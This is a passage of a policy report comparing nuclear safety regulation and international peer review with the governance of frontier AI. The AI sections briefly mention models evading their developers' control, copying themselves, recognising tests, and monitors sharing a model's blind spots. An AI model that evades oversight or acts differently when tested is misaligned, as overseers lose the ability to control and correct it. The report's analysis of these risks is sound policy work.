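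The record since 1999 is the fairest test of the 1999 target. Reactors have run for nearly 12,000 reactor-years in that time, which at the target rate would produce about 1.2 cases of core damage. The one accident, at Fukushima, destroyed three cores. This is too little evidence to show whether plants now meet the target. Visualizing Energy gives reasons to think that today's risk is lower than the long-run average, since many early accidents happened at experimental reactors and operators have learned from them.

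The targets are for calculated risk, because nobody can observe a reactor for 10,000 years to measure its accident rate. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the chains of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. This method can produce extremely low estimates. Raju quotes manufacturers' figures of about one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for one new design and one per 2 million for another, and argues that the operating record rules out rates this low. That record comes mostly from older reactors, but Raju found that the conclusion still held when assuming that safety had improved exponentially over time.

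Fukushima shows how such a calculation can fail. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. In Raju's illustration, each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, so 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 within a short time because they were all exposed to the same water.

Risk assessments are more reliable for comparing weaknesses within a plant than for predicting how often it will melt down. If a calculation shows that one pump contributes half of the total risk, replacing the pump is sensible even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. Regulators also do not fully agree on how to use the numbers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) found that they all have safety goals but express them in many ways and derive them from different assumptions. Still, they broadly agree on the definitions of core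 damage and a reactor-year, so they can argue about the same quantity.

### Switzerland's attempt to tighten Article 18

After more than 160,000 people fled their homes around Fukushima, Switzerland proposed in December 2013 adding a duty to the convention to prevent that kind of harm. The proposed paragraph for Article 18, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required designers to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would also have applied to existing plants, to identify and carry out improvements.

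The last part was the expensive one, because adding a stronger containment to a reactor from the 1970s is much harder than adding one to a new design. The European Union had adopted a directive in July 2014 that pushed its regulators in this direction, so for many European governments the amendment would have extended rules they already had to follow. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment.

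Two-thirds of the parties present and voting at a meeting in spring 2014 agreed to hold a special conference on the proposal. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, met eight times to prepare for it. By the time the conference opened on 9 February 2015, the group had concluded that consensus on the amendment was impossible. The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day.

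The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) keeps much of the Swiss objective but removes the obligation. Its principles are to guide the parties "as appropriate". New plants are to be designed to avoid large or early releases. For existing plants, governments are to have safety assessed regularly and see that "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements are made, which adds little to Article 6.

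Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Grossi warned of a "two-tiered" regime, with some countries under the new rule and others under the old. These concerns were reasonable, since a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it, but they don't fully explain the result. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said many countries had feared huge costs for upgrading old plants and that the resistance was mainly political.

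The declaration did have one practical effect, which was that the parties reported on the new principles as it asked. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), written for the 2026 review meeting, still covers them. Even after three meltdowns in a rich country with long nuclear experience, the parties would accept a duty to explain what they were doing about old reactors but not a stricter standard for them.

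### How AI rules compare

The nearest equivalents for AI are a few regional laws and the companies' own policies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

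The main duty, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what the company does to reduce that risk. A company could previously publish a framework and ignore it, but the state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, each company chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and weak thresholds are easier to comply with than strict ones.

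New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers above the same revenue level to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations, impose fines, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks companies should assess.

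Several companies had frameworks before any of these laws, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). These generally name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards on models that reach them. Where no law applies, a company can change its framework whenever it likes.

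| Duty for nuclear plants | Closest duty for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Upgrade or close unsafe plants (Article 6) | Partial: the EU can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| No operation without a licence (Article 7) | None: the EU requires notification but not prior approval |
| Regulator separate from promoters (Article 8) | Weak: no comparable duty, and the EU's AI Office also promotes AI |
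| Prime responsibility on the operator (Article 9) | Yes: all these rules place the main safety duties on the developer |
| Safety assessment throughout a plant's life (Article 14) | Partial: developers assess their own models, with some official review in the EU |
| Defence in depth (Article 18) | None explicit: companies choose their own layers of protection |
| Proven or qualified technology (Article 18) | Partial: model testing, but no agreed standard for passing |
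| Numerical target for accidents (IAEA advice) | None |

The closest match between nuclear and AI rules is Article 9 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Both sets of rules are based on the idea that the organisation running a system understands it best and should be responsible for its safety. But Article 9 also requires the government to ensure that the operator meets this responsibility, which takes skilled inspectors with access to the plant. The laws compared here vary in how far they provide for outside audits.

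The biggest legal difference is licensing. A nuclear operator must show that a plant is safe before it can start. An AI developer in California can release a model without a licence, and the state can penalise the developer later if it broke its own framework or misled the public. Later penalties may be good enough for mistakes that can be corrected, but they could come too late for a loss of control, because a fine would not bring the system back under control.

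Defence in depth has a partial counterpart in AI development. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to monitor it, and restrict which computers it can reach. None of these laws sets a minimum number of layers or requires evidence that the layers fail independently. If the monitor was trained on much the same data as the model it monitors, both could miss the same problem, as one flood disabled 12 generators at Fukushima.

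The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its members to have a licensing system and a regulator, though enforcement is weak. No comparable treaty obliges the United States or China to have either for frontier AI, and legislatures can repeal the AI safety laws they have passed.

### No agreed way to calculate AI risk

A licensing authority would need grounds for refusing a licence, which it would currently have trouble stating in numbers. SB 53 specifies how much harm makes a risk catastrophic but not how likely the harm must be, beyond "foreseeable and material". The EU's code of practice calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express the result as a probability, a score or a description in words. Two companies could therefore assess similar models and produce results that cannot be compared.

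A target like the one for reactors needs a clear definition of the accident. Core damage is fairly easy to define, although the counts in the table range from three to ten. Loss of control is harder to define because current definitions differ on who must have lost control.

A target also needs a unit of exposure. Suppose that ten companies each run five frontier models, and regulators allow one loss of control per 10,000 model-years. With 50 models running, that would allow one every 200 years. But if each model runs as 1,000 separate agents and regulators count agent-years instead, the same numerical limit would allow five a year.

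## Review of national safety reports by other states

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets no numerical target, each contracting party writes a national report on how it meets its duties. The other parties read the report and send questions, and delegates discuss the answers at a review meeting in Vienna, normally every three years. The tenth review meeting ended on 24 April 2026.

### One review cycle

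The parties met on 5 September 2024 to begin preparing for the 2026 review. They conduct each review in country groups, and this one had seven. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), each group should include at least four parties with operating plants, and no officer may serve in the group that reviews his or her own country. The parties once considered having one group per topic, but they chose country groups so that reviewers could examine a country's safety arrangements as a whole.

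National reports were due on 1 September 2025. Governments then had until 15 December to send each other written questions and until 16 March 2026 to answer them. A team at the French regulator, ASNR, drawn mainly from its regional offices, read foreign reports and wrote to more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France received more than 240 questions, which the regulator and the country's plant operators answered. Ukraine sent 276 questions while at war, according to Euratom, the European nuclear body and a party to the convention.

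Before the meeting, an officer called the rapporteur uses the questions and comments to draft a review of each country in the group, and each country can comment on its own draft. In Vienna, each country gives a presentation, answers more questions and settles the final text of its review with the rest of the group by consensus. Because the country is a full member of the group, the others cannot outvote it, though the group can record a disagreement.

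Reviewers' criticisms are either challenges, which are difficult problems or weaknesses that the country needs to deal with, or suggestions, which are more specific improvements. Reviewers also give praise, which they label as good practices and areas of good performance.

The group reviewed France's report on 17 April. According to ASNR, it praised the French nuclear industry's plan for meeting its future staffing needs as a good practice and listed nine areas of good performance. It also identified two issues for the regulator: how to review several applications for new reactors at once, and what position to take on running existing reactors for more than 60 years.

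The table compares the 2026 results, from the IAEA's summary report, with those the IAEA published after the previous meeting, in 2023. That meeting covered two cycles because the pandemic had prevented the one planned for 2020. The 2023 figures on reports and questions are for the later cycle.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 91 | 98 |
| Parties at the meeting | 81 | 87 |
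| Reports on time | 74 | 74 |
| Reports late | 9 | 11 |
| No report | 8 | 13 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Answered on time | 4,896 | 5,246 |
| Answered late | 144 | 156 |
| Never answered | 72 | 79 |
| Challenges | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | 61 | 57 |

Parties answered about 96% of the questions on time in both cycles, a high rate for a process with no penalties. But the number of reports submitted on time stayed at 74, even though seven more countries joined between the two meetings.

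In 2026, 13 parties sent no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. Mexico was the only country with operating reactors that asked no questions about other countries' reports. Some lapses mattered more. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, sent its report late, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received.

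The number of challenges fell from 201 to 164, but this is not evidence that reactors became safer. Parties noted in 2026 that the groups still used different methods and reached different kinds of findings, despite new checklists meant to improve consistency.

### Closed debates and no penalties

Article 27 of the treaty makes the debates about national reports confidential and protects commercial secrets and national security information. The public gets a summary report, which the parties adopt by consensus. The 2026 summary names all 13 parties that sent no report, but it does not name any country as having a weak regulator or an unsafe reactor.

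Officials defend this secrecy because it helps them be frank. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, surveyed the parties for its report *Nuclear Safety* (2010). About two-thirds of those that replied opposed letting the public watch the meetings. Some parties told GAO that confidentiality had made their national reports more comprehensive.

The reports have become easier to obtain. In 2008 fewer than half of the parties put theirs on the IAEA's public website. The agency now posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Governments can also publish the review their peers wrote, as the Netherlands did in 2026.

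Secrecy has made it harder for poorer countries to take part. The parties asked for an IAEA study of video links to the group sessions because such links might widen participation. The study found that the links were technically feasible but posed a risk to confidentiality, so in 2023 the parties decided to keep the sessions closed and in person. Half of the respondents to GAO's survey had said that a lack of resources limited their ability to attend, and more than three-quarters had said that it kept them from sending someone to every group.

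The convention has no sanction for a party that stays away. Article 29, on disagreements between parties, provides only for consultation. Article 5 says that each party "shall" submit a report, and Article 24 says that it "shall" attend meetings. In 2026, 13 parties did not submit a report and 11 did not attend. In response, the summary report stated that parties were "highly encouraged" to take part.

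The presidents of the two previous review meetings had also complained about partial participation. Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Congo and Libya sent no report for either 2023 or 2026. These countries have no reactors and may have few people who could write a report, so a fine would probably achieve less than the training the parties have asked the IAEA to keep providing. The lack of a penalty is a bigger weakness when a country has dangerous reactors and could afford to fix them.

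### Whether peer review improves safety

Relying on peer pressure was a compromise. Washington recounts that countries with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted mandatory controls run by the IAEA, while regulators and countries with large nuclear programmes preferred incentives. The negotiators settled on the idea that enlightened self-interest would work better than outside control.

Peer review of national safety reports comes from science and medicine, where experts judge each other's work. A careless researcher can lose grants and promotions when colleagues think badly of the work. Governments depend much less on their peers' opinions, so peer review is likely to affect them less.

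A survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the broadest evidence on whether review by other states has any effect. GAO approached 64 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the 32 that replied ran 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. Nearly all of the 32 said that the convention had been useful for safety both at home and worldwide, and three-quarters said that national reports had improved over the previous ten years.

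The survey recorded governments' opinions of a process in which they took part. Half of the governments said that the lack of performance measures limited the convention's usefulness. Without such measures, GAO could find out what officials thought of peer review but not how many accidents or equipment failures it had prevented.

GAO collected a few concrete examples of the convention's influence. Representatives of China and Pakistan said that it had influenced their countries' decisions to make their regulators more independent and effective. After foreign colleagues asked about its report for the 2008 meeting, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation standards with state governments and plant operators, though not to adopt them. The American regulator might not have raised the subject without those questions.

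In a 2026 letter to parliament, *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat), the Dutch government reported that reviewers had closed all three challenges they set the Netherlands in 2023 and had set two new ones: to keep building up enough skilled staff at the regulator, and to update laws in time for new reactors. The letter describes the new challenges as partly successors to the old ones, so "closed" seems to mean that the country had made enough progress, not that the problems had gone away. Still, parliament can now check the government's next report, due before the 2029 meeting, against the new challenges.

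The accident at Fukushima in Japan, soon after GAO's survey, is a less encouraging example. The public summary of the 2008 meeting mentioned concerns about the independence of some countries' regulators but did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether Japan was among them. Japan's regulator was still not independent when the accident happened three years later. If reviewers did raise the problem with Japan in private, Japan still did not create a separate regulator before the accident.

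Washington warned in 1997, before the first review meeting, that reviewers might be too lenient. They might sympathise with a colleague's difficulties, hope for gentle treatment when their own turn came, or want to avoid drawing public attention to the dangers of nuclear power. She recommended small groups with stable membership, visits to countries before each meeting, and a willingness to name names.

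At the 2026 review meeting, the 98 parties were divided into seven groups averaging 14 members. Over five days, 79 parties gave presentations, so each group heard two or three a day. The groups change from one meeting to the next. This lets regulators learn from a wider range of countries, but the people who hear a country's promise in 2026 may not be in its group in 2029. The guidelines partly make up for this by requiring each review to record what the country did about its earlier challenges.

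Consensus also makes the parties slow to change their own rules. In 2026 France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which new types of reactor the convention should cover. The parties agreed that the officers should consider putting a discussion of how to address the question on the agenda of the next organisational meeting.

### Zaporizhzhia and the limits of consensus

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site. The convention assumes that the government responsible for a plant can license it, inspect it and order it to shut down. Ukraine still has those duties at Zaporizhzhia but lacks the means to carry them out.

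The parties first reviewed the situation in March 2023 and adopted the summary report unanimously. The Czech regulator, SÚJB, whose head chaired the meeting, called this a great success in *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023). But the summary report referred only to "the situation in Ukraine due to the armed conflict" and did not mention the seizure of the plant. In a *Joint Statement* (2023) published by Canada's regulator, the CNSC, 41 parties regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions. They said parties had discussed the consequences of the invasion in every country group.

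By 2026 the dispute had spread to the national reports. Russia claimed in its report that the Zaporizhzhia plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. Britain replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and that accepting a report from a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated a plant could undermine the whole review. Euratom and every EU member except Hungary issued a statement listing ten articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on inspection, staffing and emergency plans. The United States had joined the 2023 statement but did not join this one.

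Even a reactor that has shut down needs electricity to cool its fuel. Shortly before the meeting, two groups of European regulators, ENSREG and WENRA, warned in their *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) that several Ukrainian sites, including Zaporizhzhia, had frequently lost all outside power, and that nuclear plants were not designed to run on emergency diesel generators for long periods. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation, reports that Zaporizhzhia lost its backup power line on 16 April, while the delegates were in Vienna, and again on 26 April.

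The delegates argued at length over how to describe the situation at the Zaporizhzhia plant before reaching consensus. The IAEA's summary report says that one party could only partially fulfil its safety duties because it had lost one of its plants through armed conflict. It does not identify the party or say who took the plant. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia, and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. The European states welcomed even this limited account because the 2023 summary had not mentioned the plant.

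Without vague wording, there might have been no report. At the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia alone blocked the final document over a clause on Ukrainian control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, The Kyiv Independent (2022) reported, citing the Guardian. The next review, in 2026, also ended without a final document, and Zaporizhzhia was again one of the disputed issues.

The parties to the safety convention settled for weaker language so that the rest of their work could continue, including thousands of questions about other countries' plants. This was probably a sensible compromise for everyone except Ukraine, which got no help from the review in recovering control of its plant. Ukraine got practical help outside the review, from some governments that sent aid and from the IAEA, which kept its own experts at the site.

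### What closed the Soviet-built reactors

Peer review also did little to close dangerous reactors that their owners wanted to keep. EU officials told GAO that the convention was never meant to do so. The terms of EU membership required Slovakia, Bulgaria and Lithuania to shut down eight reactors of early Soviet designs at Bohunice, Kozloduy and Ignalina. The two at Ignalina, in Lithuania, were of the same general type as those at Chernobyl.

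Closing the Ignalina plant was a major sacrifice for Lithuania, because it produced most of the country's electricity. The second reactor closed at the end of 2009. By the 2026 review meeting, Lithuania could report for the first time as a country with no operating nuclear installation, according to VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

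Russia went through the same peer review but kept its Chernobyl-type reactors running. It still had 11 in 2010, when its regulators told GAO that Russia had upgraded them adequately and would keep them open for the foreseeable future. The comparison with Lithuania is imperfect because Russia may have improved its reactors more than it would have without the convention. Still, peers questioned both countries about the same type of reactor, and only Lithuania stood to lose its place in the European Union.

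Financial assistance also helped, because peer review can identify that a plant needs a better cooling system but doesn't pay for one. Between the Chernobyl accident and 2010, the United States spent more than $770 million on nuclear safety in Russia, Ukraine and other countries, some of it on physical improvements to Soviet-designed reactors. The EU spent more than $1.9 billion on such assistance between 1991 and 2010.

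The EU later made safety duties binding on its existing members through a directive adopted in June 2009, which required them to write a common nuclear safety framework into national law by 2011. If a government fails to do this, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The directive drew partly on IAEA safety documents and on the convention. The convention therefore contributed to enforceable law, but only in a region that already had a court and a shared legislature.

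Neither kind of pressure works on a country that stays outside the convention. When GAO did its survey, Iran was the only country with a nuclear power programme that had not joined. Russia was helping to build Iran's Bushehr plant, and Russian officials said that further help might depend on Iran's joining. The plant started up in 2011, and Iran was still not a party in April 2026.

### AI reports that nobody has to defend

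The nearest equivalent in AI to a national safety report comes from companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they assess risks, test and secure their models, and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

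About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese company did. Under the code, developers should consider risks including models that copy themselves or train other models, which could contribute to a loss of control. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the reports. The framework also gives other companies and governments no right to question a report and get an answer.

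This is almost the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, in which reports are compulsory and the discussion of them is confidential. Publication lets journalists and researchers compare what companies say. But a company has good reason to keep its answers general if it knows that they will be public and that nobody can make it give more detail.

Suppose a developer reports that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release. A reviewer from another country could ask which version of the model it tested, whether it changed the model afterwards, whether the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and who in the company could have stopped the release. The developer might answer badly. In 2023, parties to the nuclear convention complained that some answers had no technical substance. But an evasive reply to a precise question is more informative than an unquestioned general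 statement, and reviewers could ask again in the next round.

Follow-up may be the most useful part of the review process. An AI company can currently describe a plan in one report and leave it out of the next. If reviewers had recorded the plan as a challenge, as they did with staffing at the Dutch nuclear regulator, the company would have to explain what happened to it.

Who should review the reports is less clear. Rival developers have the most expertise, but they could use their questions to seek trade secrets, or could review each other leniently, as Washington feared. Governments would be better reviewers, and several now have institutes that test AI models. Governments without a frontier developer could also take part. In 2026 only 37 of the 98 parties to the nuclear convention had a nuclear power plant in operation, under construction or permanently shut down, but many of the others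 still sent questions.

Unlike company reports, government reports would also cover how well each state supervises its own developers. American and Chinese officials would have to explain to their peers what their regulators can inspect and what they can stop. The first reports might be thin because there is not yet much national law to describe, but the gaps would be useful information.

States could review each other's AI safety reports at an existing United Nations forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI. Meetings of the Dialogue are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use them to exchange experience, but they have no duty to submit a report beforehand or to answer written questions about it. They could do both voluntarily,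 without waiting for a treaty.

Neither cost nor workload should be much of an obstacle. According to Washington, American regulators estimated that preparing for the first nuclear review meeting could cost the United States up to $1.1 million. That estimate covered 109 reactors. If 20 AI developers each received as many questions as France did in 2026, they would have about 4,800 to answer in total, fewer than the nuclear parties handled in that cycle.

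Questions alone would probably not persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model, just as they did not persuade Russia to close its Chernobyl-type reactors. Companies would take them more seriously if the answers also went to a regulator that could keep the model off the market, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

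## On-site reviews by outside experts and fellow operators

Checking a national report against the plants themselves requires a site visit. IAEA teams make these visits at a government's invitation. Plant operators also review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after Three Mile Island, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded after Chernobyl. Washington notes that the review process in the Convention on Nuclear Safety was meant to capture the collegial spirit of these visits.

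### IAEA missions to plants

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, and the first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea the following year. By October 2021 the agency had conducted 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries (IAEA, 2021). That is fewer than two missions per plant on average in 38 years, so even plants that accept reviews rarely receive one.

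The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) set out the procedure. The operator asks for a mission through its regulator or another government body, 18 to 24 months ahead. At a preparatory meeting, the agency and the plant agree on the scope, and IAEA staff teach the plant's employees how the review works. The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA safety standards and sends the team an information package at least a month before the visit.

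The IAEA chooses the team, and two of its staff lead it. The other reviewers come from operators and technical organisations. They should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, and five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. Nobody from the host country may serve.

The review takes about two and a half weeks. Reviewers read procedures and records, interview staff and watch people work, and the guidelines give priority to watching. A reviewer can compare the written instructions for a repair with what the maintenance crew actually does. Each reviewer goes over the day's facts with a counterpart from the plant, and a plant representative can attend the team's daily meetings. This helps catch misunderstandings, but it also gives the plant many chances to argue for softer findings. The plant also has more than a year to tidy up before the reviewers arrive.

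The team's findings are either recommendations or milder suggestions, and each must refer to a specific paragraph of the international standards. The report goes to the government, the operator and the regulator. The agency lifts the restriction on it after 90 days unless the country objects. Many countries and plants post their reports online themselves, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*

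A smaller team, usually including some of the original reviewers, returns 12 to 18 months later to grade the plant's progress. For example, World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reports that six people spent five days at the Belarusian plant checking what the operator had done about findings from 2019. If progress is poor on more than half of a long list of issues, the agency can recommend, but not require, that the government invite it back in a year.

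### IAEA missions to regulators

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which began in 2006, uses much the same method to review a country's regulator and the laws it works under. The reviewers are mostly senior regulators from other countries. They read the host's laws and self-assessment, interview officials, and watch the host's inspectors at work in a plant.

The host government decides what the review covers and receives the report. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. It also warns against comparing the number of recommendations between countries. This warning is sensible because the scope of reviews varies, but it removes an easy way to embarrass a government with a weak regulator.

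### INPO, WANO and the cost of a bad rating

American plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

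The public sees neither the report nor the rating. The plant's managers get both, the federal regulator's staff can read the report at the plant, and the chief executives of the other companies learn the ratings. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought that much of INPO's influence came from chief executives seeing one another's ratings.

A poor rating can also cost a company money, even if it has broken no rule. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, requires its American members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The other operators have a reason to want honest ratings, since they would share the insurer's losses from an accident. The premiums are small compared with a reactor's revenue, though, so embarrassment and fear of the regulator probably matter more. The US commission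 on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO in its 2011 report and recommended a similar body for offshore drilling.

INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure in the American industry depended on a powerful regulator in the background.

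The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was founded in 1989 and has no single regulator backing it. Each operating nuclear unit is a member, and experts from one plant review another under strict confidentiality, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). WANO aims to review each plant about every four years, more often than it did before the Fukushima accident.

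WANO's confidentiality can keep useful information from others. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has systematically collected the lessons from pre-start-up reviews of new plants, so countries building their first reactor cannot easily learn from them. In Japan, the 2007 mission found that operating experience from WANO and INPO reached the industry but not the regulator, which was the only body that could have ordered a plant to act on it.

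### Evidence that the visits improve safety

The IAEA's evidence for OSART is a count of how many of its own findings plants have acted on. By the time of the follow-up visit, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of the issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. That rate is impressive given that plants don't have to follow the advice.

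The count is weaker as evidence of safety. Members of the original team often do the grading, and the count combines finished and unfinished work. It covers only plants whose governments invited the team and then invited it back. It also measures whether a plant did what the reviewers asked, not whether it had fewer dangerous failures afterwards. A better study would track equipment failures before and after a mission and compare them with failures at similar plants that had not yet had a mission.

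INPO can cite a fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors, from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Each shutdown means something has gone wrong and puts demands on the safety systems, so the fall was a real improvement. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. Every American plant joined INPO, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison.

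Reviewers can also miss serious defects. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the federal inspectors stationed at the plant had caught it.

On-site reviews probably get many ordinary defects fixed, at least where managers want to fix them. There is much less evidence that they change the minds of governments or companies that think their safety is already good enough, as those in Japan did before Fukushima.

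### What the 2007 mission told Japan

In June 2007, a team of ten experts from nine countries, two IAEA staff members and an assistant arrived in Tokyo to review Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The heads of the French and Finnish regulators led the team. Some members had already spent four days with Japanese officials in February. The main mission lasted six days and included a visit to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

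The team found two of the weaknesses that mattered in 2011. First, Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand. Officials considered the plants safe enough because of their preventive measures, and left operators to prepare for anything worse voluntarily. Second, the law allowed inspectors to inspect plants only at set times. Some of their access beyond that depended on what the report calls a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

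The report did not give these points much prominence. It only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to severe accidents, though it made a full recommendation that inspectors should be able to inspect at any time. Neither point is among the five priorities in the executive summary, which include clearer roles for government bodies, better staff planning and franker relations with industry. A minister who read only the summary would have missed both points and read instead that Japan had a comprehensive framework and that NISA's staff were open and keen to learn.

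The 2007 team was probably too generous about NISA's independence. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* explains that NISA was part of the agency that planned the energy supply, within the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team still judged NISA "effectively independent" and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion.

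A Japanese parliamentary commission disagreed in 2012, after 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, it found "regulatory capture" in the relationship between NISA and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. This meant that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. The 2007 team had thought almost the opposite, that NISA tended to overrule operators instead of listening to them, and had urged more mutual trust.

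Both descriptions could be true, because a regulator can be fussy about paperwork and still give way on expensive safety measures. But a visiting team can see the paperwork in a week and would need much longer to find out which questions officials have stopped asking.

### From the 2007 report to the meltdowns

Japan had more than three years to act on the report before the tsunami. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA concluded that the mission's suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts in this area". A Japanese regulator who worked with a later IAEA team said that Japan had never acted on the inspection problem either, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). Japan also did not invite the agency back for a follow-up review before the accident.

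The 2015 report found that TEPCO's emergency plans did not cover the loss of power and cooling at several reactors at once. Staff had no training for a long blackout without working instruments. Rules on severe accidents might have forced the company to prepare for such an accident, and better preparation might have limited the damage. But it is far from certain that new rules would have led to new equipment by March 2011.

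The tsunami was a harder problem for this kind of review. The plant's designers had assumed a maximum flood level of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. TEPCO later ran trial calculations with a newer earthquake model, which gave flood levels similar to those in 2011. It took no further protective measures while it studied the results. The plant also had a warning in 1991, when water from a corroded pipe leaked into a room housing one reactor's emergency power system.

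A team that reviews a national regulator for six days will not normally find an operator's trial calculations. But it could notice that the regulator does not require operators to reassess natural hazards. IAEA standards called for these reassessments, but Japan had no rule requiring them. The 2007 report discussed the reviews that Japanese plants carried out every ten years, but its suggestion was about combining the results in one summary.

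In 2015 the IAEA concluded more broadly that people throughout Japan's nuclear industry and government had assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. The 2007 team had recorded this same belief as the official reason Japan had no rules on severe accidents, and had responded with a mild suggestion.

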